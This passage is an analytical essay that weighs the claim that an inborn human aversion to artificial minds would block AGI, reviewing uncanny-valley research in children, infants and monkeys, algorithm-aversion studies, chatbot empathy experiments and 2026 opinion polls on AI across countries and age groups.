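People can use debunking arguments against any view about AGI, including the view that it is impossible. In 1950 Turing replied to what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He said people seldom put it so openly, but it affects most of those who think about the question. He thought it was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and like to believe it makes humans superior.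 He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

Turing was right about the objection as he stated it, because "it would be dreadful" is no reason to think that something can't happen. But he didn't use this diagnosis to dismiss every sceptic. On the same page, he gave a short answer to the argument from Gödel's theorem but said the argument shouldn't be dismissed so lightly. Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument fails because of what it assumes about models and computers, whether or not they dread thinking machines.

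Turing's remark also raises a difficulty for the refusal argument. If people who dread thinking machines tend to persuade themselves that no one can build them, they have little reason to campaign for a ban, so a strong aversion could make them complacent.

Some critics say that belief in AGI is really a religion. William Dembski calls AGI an idol, and the scholar of religion Robert Geraci has compared the hopes of writers such as Ray Kurzweil, who expect to live on as software, with Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. The comparison is plausible, given that one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, founded a church devoted to a godhead based on AI.

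If someone expects AGI mainly because they long to live for ever, their confidence is no evidence that it is coming. The same goes for an executive whose company needs investors to believe in AGI. But these motives don't explain why AI systems' scores on FrontierMath rose so steeply. A sceptic who wants to deny that this rise brings AGI closer has to discuss the problems and how the systems solved them.

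## Testing whether aversion to artificial minds is inborn

Psychologists can test people directly, including babies who have never seen a film about robots. Most of this research concerns the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human, when their liking suddenly drops into the "valley". Their liking recovers only for a real human or something indistinguishable from one. Mori expected movement to make the valley deeper.

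### What would count as evidence

For the refusal argument, an aversion is inborn if people develop it without having to learn it from experience. Four kinds of evidence would help show that an aversion is inborn, though each can mislead.

If the aversion appears early in life, that alone would not show that it is inborn, because newborns recognise their mother's voice from having heard it in the womb. Inborn traits can also appear late, as beards do, so a late appearance would not show that the aversion is learned.

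The best evidence that the aversion is inborn would be finding it in people who have had no relevant experience, but even this test can show that a response is partly inborn and partly learned. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories are mostly unafraid of snakes. The psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys a video of another monkey reacting in terror to a toy snake, and they became afraid of snakes too. When the video was edited so that the other monkey seemed terrified of flowers, they didn't become afraid of flowers. The monkeys seem to inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes.

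An inborn aversion might also appear in related species, which would suggest that a common ancestor had it. And it might persist however much people are exposed to the thing they dislike. Such persistence matters most for the claim that a ban on AGI would last. It is weak evidence about whether the aversion is inborn, because people get used to heights, which they may be born fearing, and some never get over a learned fear of dentists.

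### Children and the robot Kaspar

In *Creepiness Creeps In*, the best-known study of children, Brink, Gray and Wellman recruited 240 children aged 3 to 18, mostly at a natural history museum in Michigan. Each watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw it from the front, with its human-like face. The others saw it from behind, where only wires and electrical parts were visible. The robot and its movement were the same in both videos, so any difference in reactions had to come from what the children could see of it.

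The children then said whether the robot was nice or creepy, whether it made them feel weird or happy, and how strongly they felt this. Nearly all also rated Nao, a friendly-looking robot. Brink and colleagues subtracted that rating to allow for differences in how children used the scale.

Only the children over about nine found the human-like view creepier than the mechanical one. The gap widened with age, from 0.18 at nine to 0.55 at sixteen on a standardised scale. To check that the youngest children understood the questions, Brink and colleagues showed 20 other three-year-olds an ordinary toy next to a strange one, and 95% correctly picked out the creepy toy.

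These results count against the theory that the uncanny valley comes from an evolved aversion to signs of disease, which almost-human faces trigger. If that theory were right, Brink and colleagues argue, even the youngest children should have found the face creepier. They prefer the theory that children gradually learn what to expect of machines and feel uneasy when a machine violates those expectations.

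The age of nine is only a rough threshold. The estimates come from a model in which the effect changes steadily with age, and the estimated effect at eight, 0.13, wasn't statistically significant. A larger sample might have put the threshold a year or two earlier. The study also compared different children at each age instead of following the same ones over time, and it used only one human-like robot. Even if the response does appear late, that doesn't prove it is learned, because an inborn response could take years to mature.

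*The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children*, however, reports that typically developing children's preference for face images first fell and then rose as the images became more realistic. Autistic children's preference did not dip. The study used pictures of faces, some with enlarged eyes, so it may have measured a reaction to odd proportions, which could develop separately from beliefs about robots.

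### Babies, and what looking time measures

Babies can't say that a robot is creepy, so researchers measure how long they look at it. If babies look longer at one picture than another, they can tell the two apart. But we can't tell from looking time alone why they looked longer. Adults look for a long time at both beautiful faces and car crashes, and they look away from both frightening things and dull ones.

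*Ethorobotics*, a paper on how people relate to robots, describes an earlier comparison of infants aged 6 to 12 months, which found that only the oldest avoided unrealistic faces. The paper cites this as support for the idea that babies have to become experts on human faces before they avoid unrealistic ones. If so, the response depends on experience that nearly every baby has, so it could be close to universal without being inborn.

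In *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces*, Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues (2012) looked for an uncanny valley between familiar and new faces. They showed 51 infants, aged about 7 to 13 months, moving images of their mother, a stranger, and a computer-generated blend of the two. The infants looked less at the blend than at either real face. They didn't look less at a blend of two strangers, so they weren't just reacting to signs of computer blending.

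The preference was significant in infants of nine months and over but not in younger ones, which Matsuda and colleagues interpret as development. However, when they compared the age groups directly, they found no significant difference. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the infants felt uneasy about the blended face or were just less interested in it. All of the faces were human, so even if the infants did feel uneasy, it wasn't about machines.

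An experiment with real robots found no uncanny valley in infants. Matsuda, Ishiguro and Hiraki (2015), in *Infant discrimination of humanoid robots*, showed 42 infants aged 6 to 14 months short videos of a woman, an android built to look like her, and the same android stripped of its clothes and silicone skin. The infants looked at the woman and the android for about the same time, and looked longest at the stripped robot.

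The babies looked longer at the bare machine than at the android or the woman. This could mean that they liked the machine more than a human being, or that they feared it more than the android, which is the opposite of what the uncanny valley predicts. The researchers offer a more plausible explanation, that the babies were curious because they had never seen anything like it. They also suggest that babies of this age can't tell the android from the woman. An inborn aversion could still appear once children can tell the difference, but the study provides no evidence for one.

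### Monkeys and synthetic monkeys

If monkeys also have an uncanny valley, science fiction probably didn't create ours. Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar (2009), in *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley*, showed five macaques real monkey faces, crude synthetic ones and realistic synthetic ones. The monkeys looked less at the realistic synthetic faces than at either of the others. As Discover's *Creepy Cyber-Monkeys Dwell in the Primate "Uncanny Valley"* explains, the researchers couldn't determine whether the monkeys were repulsed by these faces or more interested in the others.

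Later studies had different results. In *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of eleven rhesus monkeys as they looked at faces with five levels of realism. All the faces had hair and natural colouring, unlike those in earlier image sets. The main tests found no valley, though two of the many finer comparisons hinted at one, for instance in how often the monkeys looked at the eyes of expressionless faces. Carp and colleagues also describe a study of long-tailed and rhesus macaques that found no difference in looking time. That study seems to be *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar*, which calls the 2009 evidence for an evolved response "limited".

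Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*, did find a valley, but at a different level of realism from the one Mori's theory predicts. Their eight monkeys looked least at a grey computer-generated head and a coloured one without fur. They looked more at the most realistic avatar, which the theory predicts should be the most disturbing. The differences were small. In a two-second video, the monkeys typically fixed their gaze on the grey face 4.5 times and on the real one 5.2 times.

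Siebert and colleagues measured the monkeys' heart rates and filmed their expressions as well as recording looking time, and report that the avoidance came with signs of arousal. That would be better evidence of unease than gaze alone. But they lost the heart data from three of the eight monkeys to technical problems, and only three monkeys made clear facial expressions at the videos. They also couldn't compare pupil size between the kinds of head because some images were brighter than others.

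The most recent study shows how hard gaze is to interpret. Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, showed eight rhesus monkeys whole moving bodies instead of faces. The monkeys looked at a grey body fewer times than at cruder or more realistic ones, but each look lasted longer on average. This could mean that they avoided the grey body or that they stared at it, depending on which measure is used. Martini and colleagues made the reasonable choice to measure preference by the number of looks, and explain that in a video of fixed length, fewer looks tend to be longer ones.

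Carp and colleagues had noticed that valleys appeared in the studies that included grey images, and the 2026 result fits this pattern. The monkeys may simply find a grey, hairless monkey odd or boring. Martini and colleagues checked that simple image features, such as how eye-catching each picture was, did not explain their result. But the effect of grey isn't consistent, since the crude face that monkeys preferred in 2009 was also grey, with red pupils.

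If better studies eventually show that macaques do have an uncanny valley, the common ancestor of macaques and humans might have been wary of members of its own species that looked wrong, perhaps because they were sick. That would be a discovery about faces and bodies. The monkeys in these experiments didn't know they were looking at the work of a machine, so their reactions aren't evidence of how any animal feels about artificial minds.

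### What makes a robot look creepy

Human adults can report their feelings, and their answers suggest that they aren't averse to machines as such. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) showed 72 people photographs of 30 robots and 30 humans, for up to 12 seconds each. Participants rated how eerie each one was and could press a button to remove a picture. This measures avoidance more directly than gaze does, since participants could also report that they had removed a picture because it unnerved them.

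Strait and colleagues chose the pictures to distinguish between two explanations. One is that people dislike atypical features, such as a realistic human head on a plainly mechanical body. The other is that they dislike being unsure what category something belongs to, as with an android that could pass for a man. The study found that atypical features and uncertainty about category both provoked aversion, but atypical features provoked more.

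They tested these explanations on humans as well as robots. The humans with atypical features had bionic limbs, and the ambiguous ones wore black contact lenses that covered the whites of their eyes. If people can respond the same way to a man wearing these lenses, the response isn't specific to artificial beings.

Familiarity also seems to affect how eerie things look. In *A Reappraisal of the Uncanny Valley* (2015), Burleigh and Schoenherr taught people to sort unfamiliar images into two new categories, and showed them some kinds of image more often than others. Ratings of eeriness depended partly on where an image lay between the categories, but people also found the kinds they had seen less often eerier. If the same is true of androids, people should find them less eerie as they become common.

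Strait and colleagues are less optimistic, inferring that positive experience is unlikely to remove the effect because participants who already had negative attitudes towards robots were no more averse to the pictures than anyone else. But a person might approve of robots without ever having met one, so this result doesn't establish what experience would do. Testing that would require an experiment that gives people months of contact with lifelike robots.

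### Minds without faces

AGI could be a program without a face that writes contracts and designs drugs, in which case nobody would be put off by its appearance. The refusal argument therefore depends on an aversion to artificial *minds*, which a few experiments have tested for.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner made the videos of Kaspar that Brink and colleagues later showed to children. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), they found that adults who saw the robot's human-like face were more unnerved than those who didn't, and also thought the robot more capable of feeling. In a second experiment, which showed no face, people read about a computer described as ordinary, as able to plan and control itself, or as able to feel things like hunger and fear. People found the computer that could feel the most unnerving.

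This is evidence that people can be uneasy about a mind without a body. But they were bothered by the idea that it could feel, and an AGI is defined by the intellectual work it can do, which is closer to planning. An AI that assisted a chemist and never seemed to feel anything might cause little of this unease. However, people may attribute feelings to a machine whether or not it has any, especially if it talks like a person.

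Gray and Wegner also described a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear, and people found him unnerving too. This suggests that the unease comes from violated expectations. We are disturbed when a person turns out to lack feelings or a computer turns out to have them, and our expectations about computers are learned rather than inborn.

Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler tested a similar idea in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind* (2017). Their 92 participants watched in virtual reality as two digital characters had a conversation that involved empathy. Some were told that humans controlled the characters, and others that computers did. Participants who believed that the characters were controlled by computers acting on their own found the scene eeriest. Everyone saw the same scene, so the characters' appearance can't explain the difference.

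Adults can feel uneasy about artificial minds, and the best evidence on whether this unease is inborn is a less famous result from Brink and colleagues. They also asked the children whether the robot could think for itself, tell good from bad, feel pain and so on. Four-year-olds who thought that the robot had more of a mind found it *less* creepy, and the association was strong (−0.55 on the standardised scale). It had weakened to −0.23 by age nine, and by sixteen it was positive, as in adults, but not statistically significant.

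This finding is the opposite of what an inborn aversion to artificial minds predicts. It is only a correlation, so perhaps liking a robot makes young children more willing to believe that it thinks. Even then, they evidently consider having a mind a good quality in a robot.

One experiment with still younger children seems at first to support the refusal argument. In *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* (2009), Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues put 16 children aged two and three in a room with their mothers, some toys and Keepon, a 12-centimetre rubber robot that looks nothing like a human. For half of the children, a hidden experimenter made Keepon respond to what the child did, and for the others it replayed the same movements regardless. Children with the responsive robot tended to stay near their mothers at first. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these children hesitated because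 something so unlike a human was behaving like one.

Each group had only eight children, and the difference between the groups in that early period fell just short of statistical significance. Toddlers also stay near their mothers when they meet a friendly uncle. The hesitation largely wore off with exposure, before the end of the 400 seconds the researchers analysed.

### Threats to human uniqueness

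Some adults object to intelligent machines because they want humans to be special. In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people a video of robots and led some viewers to believe the robots could act autonomously. These viewers saw robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and human identity, and were more opposed to robotics research.

That last result is unusually relevant because most studies in this field measure only how people feel, not what they want done. It is about as close as an experiment has come to testing the refusal argument's step from unease to opposition. But a short video was enough to change people's answers, so their opposition depended on what they believed about the robots. The study also recorded only what people said just after the video, and their answers didn't commit them to doing anything.

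People can protect their sense of being special by changing their minds about what makes them special, which is easier than banning AI and makes a ban unnecessary. Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, found that people who had read about advances in AI gave more weight to abilities they thought AI lacked when judging what is essential to being human. If a machine can do your calculations, for example, you can decide that calculation was never essential.

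### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other researchers have studied whether people will take a machine's advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for people's reluctance to do so. In several of the experiments, people predicted how well business students would do from information in their applications, and could stake their bonus on a statistical model or on human judgement. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, but people who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human.

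When the model made a mistake, people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. An inborn dislike of machine judgement should have been there from the start, but this aversion grew when people saw the model perform.

The aversion was also easy to reduce. In a follow-up, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, which suggests that people wanted a little control.

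Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference and called it *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

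weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then changed to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.30 would have moved the same guess only to 149.

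The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they were mostly comparing it with strangers, while many of Dietvorst's participants were comparing it with themselves. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result. Professional pride may explain this better than human nature does.

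Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants in a meta-analysis called *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* They found that people tend to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. So the same person might trust AI to detect fraud but want a human therapist. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machine minds, but it fits ordinary judgements about who would do a job well.

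### Experiments with chatbots

Aversion to artificial minds should be strongest in therapy and comfort, and researchers have now tested both with chatbots. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked 556 people to rate written replies to someone describing a personal experience. People rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human writers, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

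*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies written by an AI, though some were told that a human had written them. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human was the author. They valued a reply less even if they only suspected that AI had helped the supposed human write it.

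This is better evidence of a bias against machine minds than any uncanny valley finding, since the words were the same and only their supposed source changed. It can be reconciled with the first study, which compared replies written by AI with replies written by humans, because good writing can outweigh the disadvantage of the label. Participants in the first study were also judging replies to somebody else, and people may care more about the author when they are the ones being comforted.

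The bias was strongest for replies that offered emotional sharing and care. This can be explained without an inborn aversion. A friend who says "I know how you feel" has given up some time and may know what grief is like, and people reasonably doubt that either is true of a chatbot. A widow might want her sister rather than a chatbot at the funeral, and still be happy for a chatbot to sort out the pension.

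### Which aversion the evidence supports

An inborn response to odd faces is possible but unproven. It would explain why some studies find an uncanny valley in monkeys and infants, but the studies disagree, and most rely on looking time. Defenders of the inborn view can reasonably argue that humans are born ready to learn about faces and that discomfort with odd ones follows almost automatically. Even then, a developer could avoid the problem by giving an AI system a cartoon face or no face at all.

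There is much better evidence for a learned unease about machine minds, at least among adults and for machines that seem to feel, act on their own or offer sympathy. This unease varies with the task and with what people believe about the machine, and it isn't the same as wanting to stop such machines from being built.

Nothing in this research supports a general inborn opposition to AI, and several findings count against it. Young children are more comfortable with robots they think have minds, and adults often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. An inborn opposition strong enough to stop a technology should be easier to find.

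A defender of the refusal argument could reply that none of these experiments involved anything like an AGI, and that nobody feels threatened by a program that guesses weights. People may have an inborn dislike of being dominated, which could turn them against AI once it is powerful enough to dominate them. I think this is the best version of the premise, and it may be true.

But it replaces an aversion to artificial minds with an aversion to domination, which people would feel just as strongly towards a human tyrant. That aversion would lead them to oppose AGI only if they believed AGI would dominate them. Some people believe this and others think AGI would cure their diseases, so opposition would depend on which view prevails.

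Learned unease could still be widespread and long-lasting if children everywhere learned the same things about machines. For most of the last century, they learned that machines don't reply when spoken to. Children who grow up with chatbots may learn something else, and Brink and colleagues suggest that human-like robots may one day be "comfortingly familiar" to children while still unnerving today's adults.

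## Testing whether opposition to AI is universal

If people are naturally averse to artificial minds, opposition to AI should appear in every country and generation and change little from year to year. Many polls now offer evidence on this, but hardly any include a question about whether AGI should exist, so readers have to check what the pollsters asked.

### How to read a poll about AI

Poll answers depend heavily on which aspect of AI a question mentions. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered American voters, in which 63% thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. When asked about their own lives, 30% thought it hurts and 26% thought it helps. Depending on which result they quote, people could use this poll to claim that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI or that they are evenly split.

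The word "AI" means different things to different people. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults what kind of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. So most people who tell pollsters they worry about AI probably aren't picturing a machine that can do all of a human's intellectual work.

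Questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, measure opposition to AI even less directly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise, and people might oppose an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition grew over a few months of 2026 while views of AI itself stayed the same, with 39% expecting it to harm the country and 18% expecting it to help. But local nuisance can't be the whole explanation, because in a June poll only 8% of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

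Whether people can choose a middle answer also matters. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI is bad for society, but 50% said it is good for them personally and 49% said it is bad for them (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's report carried by The Pulse of NH). Quinnipiac University's second poll called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) also asked about people's own daily lives, as did Pew and Fox.

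| Poll of Americans, 2026 | AI is good for them | AI is bad for them | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH (ABC, Post and Ipsos), October | 50% | 49% | almost none |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 34% | 53% | 13% no opinion |
| Fox News, April | 26% | 30% | 43% no difference |
| Pew Research Center, February | 23% | 31% | 27% equally good and bad, 19% not sure |

The share of people who think AI is bad for them ranges from 30% to 53% across these polls. Offering a middle answer may not explain the whole gap, because the polls also differ in other ways (Pew, for example, asked about the next 20 years). But more than 40% of people chose not to take a side when they had that option. Citing a poll without a middle answer as proof that half the country is against AI therefore means counting many people who don't feel strongly either way.

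### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans do agree that AI is moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said this, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February and let people say they weren't sure. 16% did, but 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the wording.

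The view isn't new either. In August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in a 2025 poll, 77% preferred getting AI right, even if that was slower, to rushing ahead despite mistakes, though the mention of mistakes probably favored the slower option. A majority that lasts for three years is good evidence for part of the refusal argument's second step, which says that aversion becomes lasting, widespread opposition.

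The refusal argument depends on people wanting AI stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but very few wanted to stop it completely. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The two results may be compatible, because people who want a halt until the safety checks are done might be happy for work to resume afterwards. A permanent ban would need support from people who would still oppose development after the systems had passed those checks.

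People's other demands are also about how companies develop AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A government could meet all of these demands and still allow a company to build AGI.

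Many people fear AI itself, but how many depends on the level of concern being measured. Quinnipiac University found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 33% in the ABC poll saw a *high* risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably be somewhat concerned without considering the risk high. In March, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of voters were seriously concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not.

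Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Respondents chose humans by 52% to 33%. This counts against the Frankenstein complex as an explanation of public opinion, because the complex is a fear of the creation, and most Americans seem to be more afraid of the people who use it.

### Differences between countries

Most of these polls cover one country. The best comparison across countries is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which reports surveys in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares across the countries were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. These medians give India and the Netherlands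 equal weight, so they aren't percentages of the world's population.

In Pew's survey, roughly half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. Pew interviewed people by phone in some countries, face to face in others, and mostly online in the United States, and people may express more concern online than by phone. But Pew used the phone in both Italy and South Korea, so the interview method can't explain the gap between those two countries.

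Pew Research Center found that no more than three in ten people were mainly excited about AI in any of the 25 countries it surveyed. A defender of the refusal argument can cite this finding, which suggests that some worry about AI is close to universal. But in 15 of those countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited, and people often go ahead with things they feel that way about, such as having a child.

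A June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, found an even larger spread. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil is therefore among the most hopeful countries in this survey, although it was among the most worried in the other. Opinion could have changed in a year, but Brazilians may be nervous about AI in daily life and still expect it to do their country good.

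Neither survey included China. This is a serious gap because the refusal argument is about every country that could build AGI, and China is one of the most likely to build it.

Some of the variation could reflect ignorance of AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, and people can't strongly oppose something they have barely heard of. But knowing more doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, however, half of the Americans who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

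Trust in government may matter more. Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, one of the most worried countries, only 22% trust their country to do this, compared with 89% in India. If people worry about AI because they don't trust the people in charge of it, better government could reduce that worry, but it wouldn't reduce an aversion to the machines themselves.

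### East Asia and the West

The low figure for South Korea fits a popular idea that East Asians are more comfortable with machines. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, offer historical, religious and exposure-based explanations. Early societies in both East Asia and the West probably believed that spirits inhabited the natural world. Buddhism and Shinto continued to allow for such spirits, while Western religion and philosophy increasingly set humans apart from everything else. This would help explain the contrast Kaplan drew between Western and Japanese attitudes to machines. East Asians also see friendlier robots in fiction and more robots in real life, which adds to the difference.

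The account is neat, but Yam and colleagues say that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested. Earlier studies also disagree about whether there is a difference to explain:

- Li and colleagues found in 2010 that Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did.
- Han and colleagues found Spanish parents more hostile to teaching robots than parents in Korea and Japan.
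- MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots, though the Japanese had had more contact with robots.
- Haring and colleagues found about the same level of fear in Japan and Europe.
- Bernotat and Eyssel found that Japanese participants accepted and trusted robots *less* than Germans did.

Familiarity might explain some of the disagreement, since it can make people either more or less favorable toward robots. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that Japanese people who have used robots know the machines' weaknesses as well as their strengths.

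The more recent *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, by Folk and colleagues, reports two studies with 1,659 participants in total. One compared university students of East Asian and European backgrounds, and the other compared Chinese and Japanese adults with Americans. In both, the East Asian participants were more positive about forming social bonds with a chatbot. Their stronger tendency to anthropomorphize, or attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, statistically explained the difference.

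This is a correlation, and liking a chatbot might lead people to see it as human. Still, Folk and colleagues found that people who were quicker to see a mind in a chatbot tended to like chatbots more, and Brink and colleagues found a similar pattern with four-year-olds and robots. If people were naturally repelled by the thought of a mind in a machine, we would expect the opposite.

The best evidence for reactions shared across cultures comes from measuring those that people don't report. *Interactional beings* (Diana, 2026) describes two experiments with 280 Dutch and 389 Japanese participants. They filled in a questionnaire about robots and took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. If someone is faster when "human" shares a key with "good" than when "robot" does, this counts as an implicit preference for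 humans.

On the questionnaire, Japanese participants were more positive about robots than Dutch participants. On the timed test, both groups moderately preferred humans, and Diana found no evidence of a difference between them. Perhaps people in both cultures share an underlying reaction to machines, but culture changes what they say about them.

If so, the reaction is mild. The test compares robots with humans, so it can't distinguish disliking robots from liking humans more. Most people would be quicker to associate "good" with their own children than with their neighbours', but they don't oppose their neighbours having children. Psychologists also dispute how well such tests predict behaviour. A preference that two rich countries share could still be learned, since people in both have watched the same Hollywood films for decades.

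### Young and old

In most US polls from 2026, young adults are more negative about AI than older adults, although people often assume that the old fear new technology and the young embrace it. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. According to Annenberg, 70% of adults under 30 oppose new local data centres, compared with 57% of people aged 65 or older.

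Concern about AI has only recently become similar across age groups. In the 2025 poll about getting AI right, 91% of baby boomers and 74% of Generation Z preferred slower development. In Pew's survey that year, older Americans were still slightly more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 55% of people under 30 were mainly concerned, up 24 points from 2021 and similar to other age groups.

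How much the generations differ also depends on the question. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were about AI, 78% of Generation Z and 82% of baby boomers were at least somewhat concerned. They differed much more about work, with 81% of Generation Z expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest group, who are mostly retired. Even this difference isn't certain, because CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect job losses.

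In most other countries, older people worry more, as they did in 18 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or older were mainly concerned, compared with only 18% of those under 35.

Russia has the same pattern. In November 2026 the pollster Russian Field and the science outlet Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda, a Russian newspaper, reports that 49% of those aged 18 to 29 thought the fears justified. The share rose to 55% at ages 30 to 44, 62% at 45 to 59 and 68% among people over 60. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones. A young American might say that AI is bad for society because she can't find an entry-level job, but still think fears of AI escaping human control are exaggerated.

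A universal, inborn aversion to AI can't easily explain these results. It could strengthen or weaken with age, but it should do so in the same direction in Greece and the United States. Local circumstances explain the difference more easily. Young Americans are the most familiar with AI in Quinnipiac's poll, and they are entering the labour market as employers decide what to do with it.

Young Americans are among the people who know AI best, but they are not the least worried about it. This is also evidence against dismissing the fear as nerves. If the worry came from unfamiliarity, as it seems to have in many earlier technology panics, the people who know AI best should worry least.

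### What people say and what they use

People can tell a pollster they oppose AI without giving anything up, so it helps to look at what they do. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew that they used a chatbot, and 44% said they used ChatGPT. In July 2023, only 18% had ever used ChatGPT.

Many of these users are worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and only 27% said they had never used it. The other 20% and the 27% who had never used AI make up at most 47% of Americans, so at least 53% had used AI and were concerned about it.

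Use of AI and worry about it can grow at the same time. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research things they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

So whatever these people feel doesn't stop them from talking to a machine. But people can use something without approving of it. Motorists vote for stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, and 63% of employed chatbot users in Pew's survey used chatbots for work. ChatGPT's popularity therefore doesn't show that its users would vote against restricting AI, though they might vote against losing ChatGPT.

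About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and 67% of those non-users, or about a third of all adults, told Pew that they were unlikely to start in the next year. Their behaviour looks more like refusal. Asked why they don't use chatbots, 60% of non-users cited a lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited privacy and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. People who avoid chatbots for these reasons needn't want to stop others from building or using them, just as most vegetarians don't campaign to ban meat.

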